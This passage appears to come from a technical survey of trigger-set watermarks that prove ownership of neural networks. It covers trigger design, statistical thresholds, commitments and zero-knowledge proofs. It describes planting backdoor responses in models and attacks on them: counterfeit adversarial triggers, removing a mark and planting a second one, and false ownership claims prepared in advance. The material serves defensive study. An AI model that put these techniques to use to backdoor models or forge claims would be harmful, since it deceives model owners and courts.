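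Each trigger also carries a hidden customer name. A computer stores a pixel's brightness as an eight-bit number from 0 to 255, so changing the last bit changes the brightness by only one step. Sun and colleagues overwrite these last bits with the bits of a short text such as "user fp0". The text takes 64 bits, and about half of the pixels used will already have the right last bit. On the handwritten zeros, the average squared change per pixel was 0.044, compared with 718 for a printed logo on the clothing pictures. The network learns to recognise apples or zeros without using the hidden text. A customer submits the picture to get access to the model, and the provider checks both the hidden name and the network's answer.

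Both networks learned all 100 planted answers. The watermark did not measurably reduce accuracy, which went from 89.07% to 89.22% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.31% to 90.35% on the clothing dataset.

An independent model with ten classes cannot output an eleventh, which rules out accidental matches. But a thief who has the weights can easily see the extra class and could delete that output. Sun and colleagues argue that fine-tuning cannot remove the class, and recall stayed at 100% in their fine-tuning tests, but they did not test deletion. An ordinary customer might also discover the watermark by submitting a photograph of an apple.

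Natural pictures do work better as triggers when a service filters its queries. Sun and colleagues passed the triggers through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds each image, losing fine detail and added patterns. On the CIFAR-10 network, recall fell from 100% to 85% for the apples, from 100% to 15% for logos, and from 99% to 16% for noise. With the apples, the whole picture is the trigger, so the filter had no added pattern to remove.

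### Photographs with features of two classes

Triggers that resemble the model's ordinary data do not survive extraction on that basis alone, even though a thief's queries cover the region where they lie. Li, Maharana and Guo (2024), in *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features*, planted random wrong labels on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and then extracted the model. The copy reproduced none of the 100 planted labels when it trained on the model's full class probabilities, and four when it trained only on the chosen classes. The marked network had memorised each planted label as an isolated exception, and its answers to other photographs did not reveal these exceptions.

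The MAT scheme uses photographs that already share a feature with the planted class, such as a horse with the colouring of a dog. If the network learns to label that horse "dog" because of its colour, it will also use that colour to recognise real dogs. When a thief queries the network with photographs of dogs, the thief's copy may learn the same link between colour and label, and it will then call the horse a dog too.

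To find such photographs, the owner does the following:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the task.
2. For each training photograph, subtract the score of the correct class from the highest score of any other class. A horse that scores 5.1 as a horse and 4.9 as a dog gets −0.2, while an unmistakable horse might get −8.
3. Take the 100 photographs with the highest results as triggers.
4. Label each one with the wrong class that scored highest, here "dog".
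5. Train a new classifier on these photographs and the rest of the data.

The full scheme adds a training term that pulls the network's representation of each trigger toward the average representation of its planted class. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on the network's class probabilities gave 74% of the planted answers, and one trained only on the network's chosen classes gave 56%. On ImageNet the figures were 82% and 6%, but the second copy was only 5.84% accurate on the real task, so it had copied almost none of the network's ability.

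Choosing ambiguous photographs did not itself reduce accuracy. Without the extra term, MAT's CIFAR-10 model was 91.7% accurate, compared with 90.4% for the model with random wrong labels. The extra term lowered accuracy to 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and by almost five points on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher with the term.

A more serious problem is that independent models share some of the answers. If one network nearly classifies a horse as a dog, another may well classify it as a dog. Li and colleagues compare each suspect model with an unmarked one and report a p-value, the probability of so large a difference if the two models behaved alike. Without the extra term, a CIFAR-10 copy with 52% recall had a p-value of about 10⁻⁴. A rival scheme had lower recall, 46%, but much stronger evidence, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. The likely reason is that the unmarked model already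 gave many of MAT's planted answers. With 100 triggers, the reported p-values are consistent with an unmarked model that gives roughly a quarter of those answers on CIFAR-10 and nearly half on ImageNet. High recall on natural-looking triggers is therefore weak evidence until the owner has tested unmarked models on the same triggers.

### One label or many

MAT's tests also measure the effect of the label separately from that of the photograph. When the same ambiguous photographs were given random wrong labels, the extracted CIFAR-10 model gave 32% of the planted answers, down from 74%. On CIFAR-100, the share fell from 77% to 15%. Random labels also reduced the marked model's accuracy by 2.2 and 3.8 points on the two datasets. A label that suits the picture is easier to learn and to pass on to an extracted model, but an independent model is also more likely to give it for the same reason.

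Random labels don't have that weakness, but a network has to learn each one separately. Ngo and colleagues compared a shared label, "airplane", with several labels on sets of 200 triggers. In most cases, recall after fine-tuning was higher with the shared label, and the difference was clearer in vision transformers than in ResNet-18s. They suggest that using several labels takes up more of the network's capacity and leaves fewer examples of each label.

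When all the triggers share a label, however, many matches may amount to a single coincidence, as with IBM's unrelated key. Choi and colleagues fed 10 million random inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which put 99.62% of them in a single class and never used five of the ten classes. An innocent model could therefore give nearly every planted answer if the owner happened to choose the favoured class as the shared label for noise-like triggers, but would give almost none if the owner chose an unused class.

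This also makes some of Ngo and colleagues' extraction results hard to interpret. With ordinary training, their extracted ResNet-18 labelled 18% of the house numbers "airplane", which an independent model might also do.

### One pattern or many pictures

The owner can also choose between one pattern that works on many pictures, such as a printed logo, and a list of pictures with nothing in common. In *SEW*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trigger can change and still work. They added random noise to the triggers of marked networks and increased its standard deviation until the network was as likely to output another class as the planted label. A high standard deviation at that point means that many near-copies of the trigger also work.

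| Trigger design | Noise tolerated on CIFAR-10 | Noise tolerated on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise pattern, one label | 0.368 | 0.372 |
| Printed text, one label | 0.351 | 0.318 |
| Unrelated pictures, one label | 0.270 | 0.157 |
| Frontier stitching | 0.224 | 0.216 |
| Abstract pictures, random labels | 0.066 | 0.044 |

Ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs tolerated about 0.067, so the network treats an abstract picture about as precisely as a real photograph. A shared pattern works over a much larger range of inputs, which gives an attacker more chances to find one. The pattern is also easy to copy. When Li and Zhang printed the logo "TEST" on new photographs, the marked networks gave the planted answer for more than 91% of them on average. The encoder changes each photograph differently, so an attacker can't copy the changes from one to another.

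The unrelated pictures and the abstract pictures both come from outside the task, yet the unrelated ones tolerate about four times as much noise. The labels probably explain much of this difference. The network can treat the unrelated pictures as one broad group because they all share a label, but it has to tell the abstract pictures apart because their labels are random.

If a trigger works only in its exact form, a service could spoil it by adding a little noise to every query. Qiu and colleagues tested this on triggers they had deliberately made precise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 cut recall from 100% to 15%, but it also cut the network's ordinary accuracy from 93% to 63%, a loss few services could accept.

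On standard image benchmarks, fidelity gives little reason to prefer one trigger design over another. Printed text lowered accuracy by 1.55 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and abstract pictures by 0.17, but on CIFAR-10 text lowered it by 0.30 and abstract pictures by 0.65. Ngo and colleagues tested noise, text, unrelated pictures and adversarial examples with both ways of labelling. Under ordinary training, every ResNet-18 learned all its triggers and came within half a percentage point of the unmarked model's accuracy.

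Triggers can reduce accuracy more in other tasks than in photograph classification, where losses have been small. *StealthMark* (2026) covers medical segmentation, in which a model outlines a structure in an image. It measures accuracy by the Dice score, the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one. Triggers made with a small patch or printed text lowered this score by 4% to 9%.

### How many triggers

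Most of these schemes use between 50 and 200 triggers. Out-of-distribution triggers are effectively unlimited, but each one takes a share of the training. At a fixed exposure ratio of 1%, doubling Poursiami and colleagues' 50 triggers would cut the copies of each digit trigger from nine to five.

Good in-distribution triggers can run out. Li and colleagues varied the size of MAT's trigger set from 50 to 200 photographs and found almost no change in accuracy on the real task. But an extracted CIFAR-10 model gave the planted answer for 75 of 100 trigger photographs and only 88 of 200, because the training data contained few others that combined the features of two classes as clearly as the first hundred.

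## How many matching answers are enough

An independent ten-class model matches about ten of the owner's 100 planted answers, but could match 17 by chance. A heavily altered copy of the owner's model may match only 20. The owner needs to set a cut-off and know how often an independent model would reach it by chance.

### The innocent explanation

The owner can use a hypothesis test to decide how many matches are enough. The *null hypothesis* is the innocent explanation, that the suspect model has no connection with the trigger set. The *p-value* is the probability of getting at least as many matches as the owner counted if the null hypothesis is true. Before the test, the owner chooses a *significance level* α, such as 1%, and rejects the null hypothesis only if the p-value is below α. The threshold is the smallest number of matches that gives a p-value below α.

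The test can wrongly identify an independent model as a copy (a false positive) or fail to detect a real copy (a false negative). *LiteGuard* (2026), a scheme for recognising copied models from their behaviour, lists mistaken legal claims, needless compliance procedures and damaged reputations among the harms of a false positive. A higher threshold makes false positives rarer but false negatives more common.

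The chance that a suspect is innocent depends on how common copies are among the models the owner tests, as well as on the p-value, so a p-value of 1% does not mean a 1% chance of innocence. A tiny p-value shows that the model's answers depend on the secret labels, but it does not prove theft, because the same would be true of a licensed copy or of a rival's model trained on data that included the leaked trigger set.

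### Chance matches when the labels are random

Suppose the owner has N triggers and draws each label separately and uniformly from C classes. An independent model then matches each label with probability 1/C, whatever its bias toward particular classes, and one draw has no influence on the next. The number of matches M therefore follows the binomial distribution:

P(M = j) = (N choose j) · (1/C)^j · (1 − 1/C)^(N−j)

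Here "N choose j" is the number of ways to pick which j of the N triggers match. The p-value for m matches is the sum of these probabilities from j = m to j = N. All the randomness comes from the labels, so the formula holds even if the pictures look alike, provided the owner fixed the labels before seeing the suspect's answers.

With 100 triggers and ten classes, the number of chance matches has a standard deviation of three. Suppose the owner counts 30. The Chernoff bound gives a quick upper limit on the probability of matching a share q or more:

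P(M ≥ qN) ≤ exp(−N · D), where D = q ln(qC) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − 1/C))

For q = 0.3, D is 0.1537 and the limit is 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about 2 in 10 million. Adding up the binomial terms gives the exact probability, 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 41 million. Thirty matches are therefore very strong evidence, even though the suspect model's other 70 answers don't match the planted ones.

The same sum gives the threshold for any significance level:

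| Significance level | Matches needed out of 100 | Exact chance of that many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 4.0% |
| 1% | 19 | 0.46% |
| 0.1% | 21 | 0.08% |
| 1 in a million | 28 | 0.35 in a million |

The last level is the one that *Cert-LAS* uses for image generators, with a related exact test.

Poursiami and colleagues tested the formula experimentally. For each of four datasets, they ran 36,000 tests that should have failed, using unmarked models and marked models with trigger sets from unrelated keys. With 50 triggers and ten classes, the 1% level requires 11 matches, and the formula predicts that 0.935% of innocent models will reach that number. The observed rates were 0.925% on handwritten digits and 0.966% on pictures of clothing. The 0.1% level requires 14 matches, for which the formula predicts about ten false positives in 36,000 tests. The experiments produced about five on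 one dataset and 15 on the other, which is reasonable agreement for such small counts.

The formula needs a small change for photographs with deliberately wrong labels. If the owner draws each label at random from the C − 1 wrong classes, an independently trained model cannot match the owner's label when it classifies the photograph correctly, and matches it with probability 1/(C − 1) when it misclassifies the photograph. The formula does not apply when the owner picks labels because they suit the picture, as MAT does with its dog-coloured horse.

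### How many triggers the owner needs

Adi and colleagues' formal procedure accepts a claim if the suspect model misses at most a share e of the planted answers. A dishonest claimant who commits to random labels in advance would need luck to match at least 1 − e of them. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this, because under it the average of N independent results, each between 0 and 1, exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²).

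The expected share of matches is 1/C, so the claimant has to exceed it by t = 1 − e − 1/C. To keep the chance of success at or below 2⁻ⁿ, the owner needs exp(−2Nt²) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ. Taking logarithms and solving for N gives:

N ≥ n ln 2 / (2(1 − e − 1/C)²)

For n = 40 (odds of about one in a trillion), ten classes and a tolerated error rate of 0.1, the right-hand side is 27.7/1.28 = 21.7, so 22 triggers are enough. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number needed here, and the exact binomial sum shows that 15 are enough.

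Adi and colleagues use the same inequality but print the bound as |T| > n ln(2)/(1/|L| + ε − 1), where |T| is the number of triggers, |L| the number of classes and ε the tolerated error rate. This version lacks the square and the factor of two, and its denominator is negative in any realistic case. With the numbers above, the bound is −35 triggers, so every trigger set satisfies it. These errors do not affect their experiments, since their 100 triggers are far more than the corrected formula requires.

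Those extra triggers help when a thief has altered the copy. To accept a suspect that gives only 30% of the planted answers, at the same odds of one in a trillion, the owner needs 347 triggers by Hoeffding's inequality or 181 by the tighter Chernoff bound. A copy that gives 20 of 100 planted answers passes at the 1% level but fails at 0.1%. With 400 triggers and the same 20% match rate, the p-value would be below 2 in 100 million. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), which marks models against extraction, calculates the number of queries from the two error rates the owner will accept and the strength of the mark in the copy.

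### A coin-flip model

Frontier stitching trains a model to classify slightly altered images correctly, so its labels are not random and 1/C is the wrong probability. Le Merrer and colleagues instead assume that each image lies so close to a border between two classes that only those two are plausible, and that an unmarked model is equally likely to choose either. The number of errors on a key then follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2.

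The paper requires a p-value below 0.05. An unmarked coin-flipping model makes at most 41 errors on 100 images with probability 0.044, and at most 42 with probability 0.067, so the test can allow 41. For 20 images it can allow 5 (0.021) but not 6 (0.058). The paper gives the tolerances as 42 and 6, which fit its algorithm because it accepts a model only if the model makes *fewer than* that many errors.

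The 5% significance level is based on coin flips, and it applies to honest networks only to the extent that their answers match as often as coin flips would. A network that correctly classifies 70% of the altered images would pass the 100-image test about 99% of the time without any connection to the owner. This explains why unmarked networks passed when the alterations were small, since slightly altered digits are easy for any good classifier.

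*FIT-Print* (2025) makes a related calculation for a scheme that reads one bit from the suspect's response to each test input. It limits the number of wrong bits to keep the probability of a false alarm below a chosen bound.

### Triggers that match together

The binomial test can fail badly when a scheme gives every trigger the same label, as several do. Suppose the owner draws one label at random for all 100 triggers, and a model that was not copied from the owner's puts every strange picture into a single class. With ten classes, that class matches the owner's label one time in ten, and the model then gives all 100 planted answers. The binomial formula puts the probability of that result at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ because it treats the 100 matches as independent. The classifier that Choi and colleagues fed random inputs comes close to this case.

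More triggers would not help, because the owner made only one random draw from ten classes, and that draw alone cannot support a p-value below 1/10.

Partial dependence between triggers also weakens the evidence. If chance matches on any two of N triggers have correlation r, the variance of the number of matches is 1 + (N − 1)r times what it would be if the triggers were independent. With 100 triggers and a correlation of only 0.1, that factor is 10.9, so the set provides about as much evidence as nine independent triggers.

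Recent papers still use the simple formula with a shared label. *DeepTracer* (2025) builds its triggers by combining pictures from four classes and gives them all one target label. It then considers a user who tries to claim the model with 2,000 made-up pictures, and assumes that the model gives each one the target label with probability 1/10. The chance of reaching the 20% threshold is then below 10⁻³⁸. But 2,000 similar pictures will tend to receive the same label, so the true chance depends mostly on whether the model puts that kind of picture in the target class.

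An owner who gives every trigger input the same label instead of random ones, perhaps because a shared label lasts better under fine-tuning, needs another source of evidence.

### Measuring luck on independent models

One way to set the threshold is to test the triggers on models known to be independent and count the matches. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, needed thresholds for 11 schemes to compare how well they survive removal attempts, and found no usable ones in the original papers. For each scheme, they generated 100 keys of 100 triggers each and tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. They then fitted a normal curve to the results and set the threshold so that 5% of the curve lay above it.

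| Trigger design | Threshold on CIFAR-10 | Threshold on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures, random labels | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Unrelated pictures, one label | 14.9% | 0.7% |
| White square on photographs, one label | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Noise on photographs, one label | 48.7% | 2.3% |
| Frontier stitching | 53.3% | 71.6% |

The threshold for the last three designs varied with the settings, and the table gives the highest. The 15.0% for random labels is almost exactly what the binomial formula predicts. The noise design requires nearly 49 matches in 100 on CIFAR-10, so an owner who relied on the formula and accepted 16 as proof could easily accuse an innocent model. The other two shared-label designs required no more matches than random labels did, but an owner can't know whether the formula's threshold is high enough for a design without measuring. On ImageNet, frontier stitching requires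 about 72 correct answers, well above the 59 that satisfy the coin-flip test.

The normal curve introduces errors of its own. With 1,000 classes and random labels, a threshold of 0.7% means that one match in 100 is enough, and an innocent model has a 9.5% chance of at least one match rather than the intended 5%. Requiring two matches would reduce the chance to 0.46%. The curve also fits poorly when triggers tend to match all together or not at all. In the extreme case, all the triggers share one label and an innocent model puts them all in one class, so it has a 10% chance of matching all 100 and otherwise matches none. The number of matches then has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, which puts the fitted threshold at about 59, and an innocent model still passes it 10% of the time.

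Without a fitted curve, the owner can rank the suspect among the independent models. If k of n independent models match at least as many triggers as the suspect does, the *calibrated* or *conformal* p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which is 3.2% with 30 independent models. *Watermarking* (2026), which applies the method to marked text, points out that a 1% level takes at least 99 calibration examples. A level of one in a million would take 999,999 independent models, more than any owner will train. With random labels, the owner can get such a level from the design of the trigger set alone.

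When no 1/C is available, some owners combine measurement with a formula. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, train a language model to phrase its conclusions in private sentence structures, which an unmarked model may also produce by accident. From unmarked control models they estimate that this happens in at most 2.95% of answers. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a threshold for 100 questions and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000:

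100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5

They round this up to 22. An exact binomial calculation with the same accident rate would require only ten, so the threshold has a wide margin. But both calculations assume that the answers are independent and that the suspect model resembles the control models.

That resemblance is the weak point of every measured threshold. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether one language model derives from another without planting a watermark. They send both models random prompts and check whether the two agree on the next token more often than with any model in a control group. Across more than 600 public models, 90% to 95% of the pairs they flagged were related, and they found 80% to 90% of the related pairs. They warn that general language models make bad controls for a programming model, because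 any two programming models agree more with each other than with a general one, and ordinary similarity would look like copying. Using more prompts cannot correct this error, and the significance level does not account for it.

Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, show that a threshold set on one kind of data can give far more false positives on another. They studied watermarks in generated text and images, including SynthID, Google's text watermark. They calibrated SynthID's detector to give 1% false positives on ordinary web text, and it worked on similar text. On Python code, all 1,000 keys had false positive rates above 1.5%, and the average key flagged more than a third of the unmarked samples. A threshold measured on one family of image classifiers could fail in the same way on another.

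### Comparing each trigger with its clean twin

IBM's control, which submits a photograph without the added pattern, also helps correct for a model's bias toward one class. A model that was not copied but favours "airplane" will tend to favour it with and without the pattern, so the bias cancels. If the service returns probabilities and not just a class name, the owner can also measure how much the pattern changes them, which gives more information per query than counting matches.

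*Holmes* (2025) sets out such a test for comparing older backdoor watermarks. For each pair, the owner subtracts the probability of the target label on the clean photograph from its probability on the marked one. The null hypothesis is that the average difference is no more than a margin τ, which prevents the owner from making an accusation over a difference that is real but trivial. A paired t-test compares the average difference d with its own uncertainty:

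t = (d − τ) / (s/√N)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose that over 100 pairs the pattern raises the probability of "airplane" by 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.40, and the margin is 0.20. Then t is 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.7%. *ArmSSL* (2026) uses a paired t-test with a margin to test classifiers that a thief has built on top of a stolen image encoder, a network that turns pictures into numerical descriptions.

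Pairing removes a model's bias about the photograph but not its bias about the pattern. If heavy speckle makes any classifier more likely to answer "airplane", every independent model will also show a significant difference between the clean and marked photographs. The owner can check for this by testing the same photographs on independent models, or by adding other patterns that were never planted. Abstract pictures have no clean version, so the owner has to rely on random labels or measured thresholds.

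### Many suspects, many keys

An owner who searches for copies may test thousands of services. At the 1% level, which requires 19 matches out of 100, each honest service has a 0.46% chance of failing the test. The owner should therefore expect about 46 false positives among 10,000 honest services. If the search also includes one real copy, about 98% of the accusations will be wrong.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation among 10,000 services below 1%, the owner tests each service at a significance level of one in a million, which requires 28 matches. If the owner has 1,000 keys, perhaps one per customer, and tries each on all 10,000 services, that makes ten million tests and requires 33 matches. With random labels, ten million tests raise the threshold only from 19 to 33 because the probability of matching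 by chance falls quickly as the number of matches rises. Calibrated p-values cannot support corrections this large because they would need an enormous number of independent models.

The Holm–Bonferroni method is somewhat less strict. It sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on up to α. Nikolić and colleagues use it because their test compares the suspect with every control model. When there are several possible parents, they pick the one that agrees most with the suspect, then test whether its lead over all the other candidates and controls is significant.

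The binomial guarantee is an average over all the label lists the owner might have drawn, but the owner draws one list and uses it for every test. Dao and colleagues give an example in which 90% of keys never produce a false positive and the other 10% produce one in a tenth of cases. The false positive rate averages 1% across keys, but it is 10% for an owner who draws a bad key. This can happen with trigger sets if classifiers trained independently on similar photographs label the abstract pictures alike. A list that happens to match one classifier on 19 pictures will then match many of the others too.

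Dao and colleagues measured false-positive rates for GaussMark, which hides its key in a language model's weights. With the test set to a 1% false-positive rate, the measured average was 1.00%, but on one text collection about 10% of the keys had rates above 1.5%.

They remedy this by running the test at α²/4. The proof uses Markov's inequality, which states that a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. If the average false-positive rate over keys is at most α²/4, the chance of drawing a key whose own rate exceeds α/2 is at most α/2. The chance of either drawing such a key or getting a false positive from any other key is therefore at most α. The argument requires no calibration data and applies to any test with a valid bound on its average false-positive rate, including the binomial test with random labels. For α = 1%, the stricter level is 0.0025%,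 which raises the threshold in the ten-class example from 19 matches to 25.

In Dao and colleagues' experiments, no key exceeded a false-positive rate of 1.5% at the stricter level. GaussMark's detection rate fell the most, from 99.4% to 89.4%, while most of the others lost less than five percentage points. An unmodified copy of the photograph classifier would give all 100 planted answers and pass either threshold. The six extra matches required by the stricter threshold matter only for a copy that still gives about a fifth of the planted answers.

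## Showing that a claim of ownership was not made up later

A match on 28 of 100 planted answers is strong evidence only if the owner fixed the labels before seeing the suspect model's answers. Otherwise the claimant may have copied the labels from the model. *MeMark* (2026), which presents a watermark for spiking neural networks (networks whose units communicate in brief pulses), tests this kind of claim. At first, 16 of the claimant's 32 secret bits matched an unmodified model's outputs, about what coin flips would give. After choosing the key to fit answers the model already preferred, the claimant matched all 32.

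High trigger recall shows only that a model's outputs match a list of trigger inputs and labels. To prove ownership, the claimant also has to show that the list existed before they could have fitted it to the model.

### Two kinds of rival claim

*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways for a thief to claim ownership of a stolen model. In an *ambiguity attack*, the thief leaves the model unchanged and searches for counterfeit triggers, which are inputs that already produce the answers the thief wants. In *ownership piracy*, the thief trains a second trigger set into the model.

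Counterfeit triggers are adversarial examples. The thief might start with photographs of apples and adjust their pixels slightly to raise the classifier's score for "airplane" until it gives that label. The thief can then present the apples as a key made of unrelated images, like IBM's. Choi and colleagues' ambiguity attack succeeded against all three of IBM's designs and against abstract pictures with random labels, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

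After either attack, the owner and the thief each have a trigger set that the model answers as they predicted, so a judge cannot tell from the answers alone who is lying.

### Committing to the list before releasing the model

Adi and colleagues use commitments to show that an ownership claim was not made up later. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the contents until the sender opens it (the *hiding* property), and the sender cannot change the contents after handing it over (the *binding* property). The sender can make a commitment by combining the secret with a random string and publishing a cryptographic hash of the result, a short value that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. There may be only ten possible labels, so without the random string anyone could hash all ten and see which one matches.

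For the company with 100 abstract pictures, the protocol works as follows:

1. The company draws the pictures and labels, and picks a separate random string for each picture and each label. It computes 200 commitments.
2. It keeps the pictures, labels and strings secret and publishes the 200 commitments on a time-stamped bulletin board, such as a blockchain.
3. It trains the model on the trigger set and releases it.
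4. In a dispute, it gives the secrets to a judge. The judge checks that every label is wrong for its picture, that every commitment opens correctly, and that the suspect model gives all but a small share of the planted answers.

The judge needs to check that the labels in the trigger set are wrong, because every accurate classifier would match a list of ordinary photographs with correct labels. An abstract picture has no correct label, so any label counts as wrong.

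Adi and colleagues require the owner to publish the commitments before the judge runs the test. The judge also has to compare time stamps, because a thief could find counterfeit triggers and publish commitments to them before going to the judge. If the owner published before releasing the model, a thief who needed to see the model to find counterfeit triggers will always have the later stamp.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison an explicit step. In its version, the commitment also covers the owner's identity and the model itself. Including the owner's identity prevents someone who learned the opened secrets at one trial from presenting them as their own at the next.

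### What the security proof assumes

Adi and colleagues define security as four properties and prove that their protocol has all four if the commitment scheme is secure and the backdoor is what they call *strong*.

| Property | What it requires | Main basis of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality-preserving | The marked model is about as accurate as an unmarked one | The definition of a backdoor |
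| Non-trivial ownership | Nobody can prepare a key in advance that passes on a model they have never seen | Binding commitments, and assumptions about how models make mistakes |
| Unremovability | Nobody can quickly turn the marked model into an equally accurate one that fails the test | The strong backdoor |
| Unforgeability | Nobody who sees only the model and the published commitments can open those commitments and pass the test | The commitment scheme |

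A backdoor is strong if two randomly drawn trigger sets almost never share an input and the planted answers persist in the time-based sense. This kind of persistence means that any method that removes the planted answers could make any other model accurate just as quickly.

The proof of unremovability depends on that definition. It assumes, for contradiction, that a thief has a fast removal method that uses the marked model and the published commitments. The proof then replaces the commitments one at a time with commitments to unrelated triggers. Because commitments hide their contents, the method must work almost equally well after each replacement, so it gets no useful information from them. By persistence, the same method would turn even a useless model into an accurate one in the same short time. This contradicts the assumption that accurate models take much longer to train.

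In the proof, the commitments guarantee only that publishing them does not help the thief. The rest depends on the backdoor persisting, which the proof assumes. If a little further training erases the planted answers from a real network, its backdoor was not strong, and the theorem does not cover that network.

The proof of non-trivial ownership makes two more assumptions. The first is that a model labels meaningless inputs at random. But when Choi and colleagues fed random noise to a classifier, it put nearly all of the noise in one class. The second is that an accurate model will be right about most of the meaningful inputs a claimant fixes in advance. Adversarial examples undermine this, because a claimant can choose inputs that accurate models get wrong.

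### Proving ownership more than once

Opening the commitments reveals the trigger set, so an owner may be able to use this proof only once. An owner could plant several sets and reveal one per dispute, but a model can hold only a limited number before its accuracy drops. Adi and colleagues therefore sketch a protocol that an owner can repeat indefinitely. It uses a *zero-knowledge* proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

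Someone has to look at the pictures to check that their labels are wrong, a difficulty the protocol handles with *cut-and-choose*. The owner commits to, say, 400 triggers and their labels, and the verifier flips a coin for each pair. The owner opens the roughly 200 pairs that came up heads, and the verifier checks that their labels are wrong. The owner plants only the unopened pairs in the model.

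A dishonest claimant could put correctly labelled photographs in the list so that any accurate model would match them. Each photograph has an even chance of being opened, so the chance that none is opened is about one in a million for 20 photographs and one in a trillion for 40. If every opened label is wrong, the verifier can therefore conclude that most of the unopened labels are wrong too. To avoid a live exchange, the owner can replace the coin flips that choose which entries to open with bits from a hash of the commitments. The owner cannot easily control these bits, and anyone can recompute them.

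The owner then proves in zero knowledge that the unopened commitments contain triggers and labels, and that the suspect model gives the triggers nearly all of those labels. Both sides must convert the model into a logical circuit for this proof, so the verifier needs the model's weights. The protocol suits a published model or one that a court has obtained, but not a service that only answers queries.

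Adi and colleagues left an efficient implementation as an open problem. In *ZKROWNN*, Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023) built one for a related kind of watermark, a secret bit string that can be read from a network's internal signals when the network receives secret inputs. The proof covers the computation up to the marked layer, the extraction of the bits and their comparison with the owner's string. On image-recognition networks, the proof took as little as 11 seconds to produce and a millisecond to check, and it was only 128 bytes even in their largest example.

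Those times are for small networks with the mark in the first hidden layer. A trigger set's planted answers appear only at the output, so a proof for one would have to cover every layer. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes the method as hiding both the trigger and the model's details, but the model is among the public values in Sheybani and colleagues' algorithm.

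They also assume that the claimant follows the protocol honestly. Their circuit checks that the claimant knows a key that fits the model, but not when the claimant chose it. A key fitted afterwards, like the one in *MeMark*, would presumably pass. A zero-knowledge proof of ownership therefore also has to refer to an earlier commitment, as in Adi and colleagues' design.

### Second marks and unmarked originals

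Adi and colleagues tested ownership piracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers they had watermarked from scratch. They added a second trigger set of 100 new images, training for as many passes as they had used for the first. Then they fine-tuned the whole network; in one version, they first replaced the output layer's weights with random ones. Recall on the original trigger set improved, while recall on the added set fell sharply.

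The likely reason is that a pirate can mark a model only after it has been trained, and marks added then are less durable. A judge with the weights could test for this by fine-tuning the disputed model and seeing which trigger set lasts. The judge would learn little from the test if the owner had also marked the model after training.

Lee and colleagues propose a simpler test, in which the judge asks both sides for an unmarked model that is about as accurate as the disputed one. The owner can hand over the version from before marking, but the thief has no such version because they took the model after it was marked. The thief might try to make one by removing the owner's mark, but Lee and colleagues argue that a thief able to do that would have deployed the cleaned model and avoided the dispute.

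One weakness of this reply is that a thief may learn how to remove the mark only after the dispute begins, for example when the owner reveals the triggers in court. Lee and colleagues' own attacks, designed with knowledge of the watermarking method, defeated all 11 schemes they tested. The proposal also conflicts with Adi and colleagues' advice to mark a model from scratch. An owner who follows this advice has no unmarked version and would have to pay for a second training run to make one.

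A thief might also invent a watermark, subtract it from the stolen weights, and present the result as the original model before marking. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) considers this attack. In its scheme, the owner's mark remains detectable in the fake original, so the thief cannot produce a model free of it.

Lee and colleagues argue that a sensible pirate would remove the owner's mark before planting a new one. They tested this attack on 11 schemes and report that all were vulnerable. Once the pirate has removed the owner's planted answers, an earlier time stamp does not help the owner, because the suspect model fails the owner's test.

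### False claims prepared in advance

Time stamps stop people from fitting a trigger set to a model they have already seen. Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser doesn't need to see the model first. The accuser commits to adversarial examples that fool most classifiers trained for the same task, waits for somebody else to release such a classifier, and accuses them of theft.

The attack requires data similar to the suspect's training data, but no access to the suspect model and no knowledge of its design. The accuser trains a model F₀ and several others, F₁ to F_k, for the same task. Starting from an ordinary photograph x with correct label y, the accuser changes its pixels to raise the combined error

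E(x) = J(F₀, x, y) + (1/k) · [J(F₁, x, y) + … + J(F_k, x, y)]

where J is the error that training normally reduces. Each step moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises E, as in frontier stitching, and the accuser takes 100 steps while keeping each pixel within 16 brightness levels of its original value. The pictures remain easy for a person to recognise. The accuser labels each one with the wrong class that the models now tend to give, then publishes a time-stamped commitment.

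The claim passes every formal check. The commitment is genuine and early, and the labels are wrong, so the claim would also pass cut-and-choose. But the binomial test is invalid here because the accuser did not draw the labels at random.

Liu and colleagues tested six ownership schemes, using several match-rate thresholds. A *mixed* threshold averages the match rates of independent models and extracted copies. The strictest threshold is the lowest match rate among the extracted copies. It makes false claims hardest but lets a thief escape by altering a copy slightly. The table gives the results for Adi and colleagues' scheme when the suspect and the accuser used different network designs and training data.

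| Suspect model | Mixed threshold | Strictest threshold | Matches with the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
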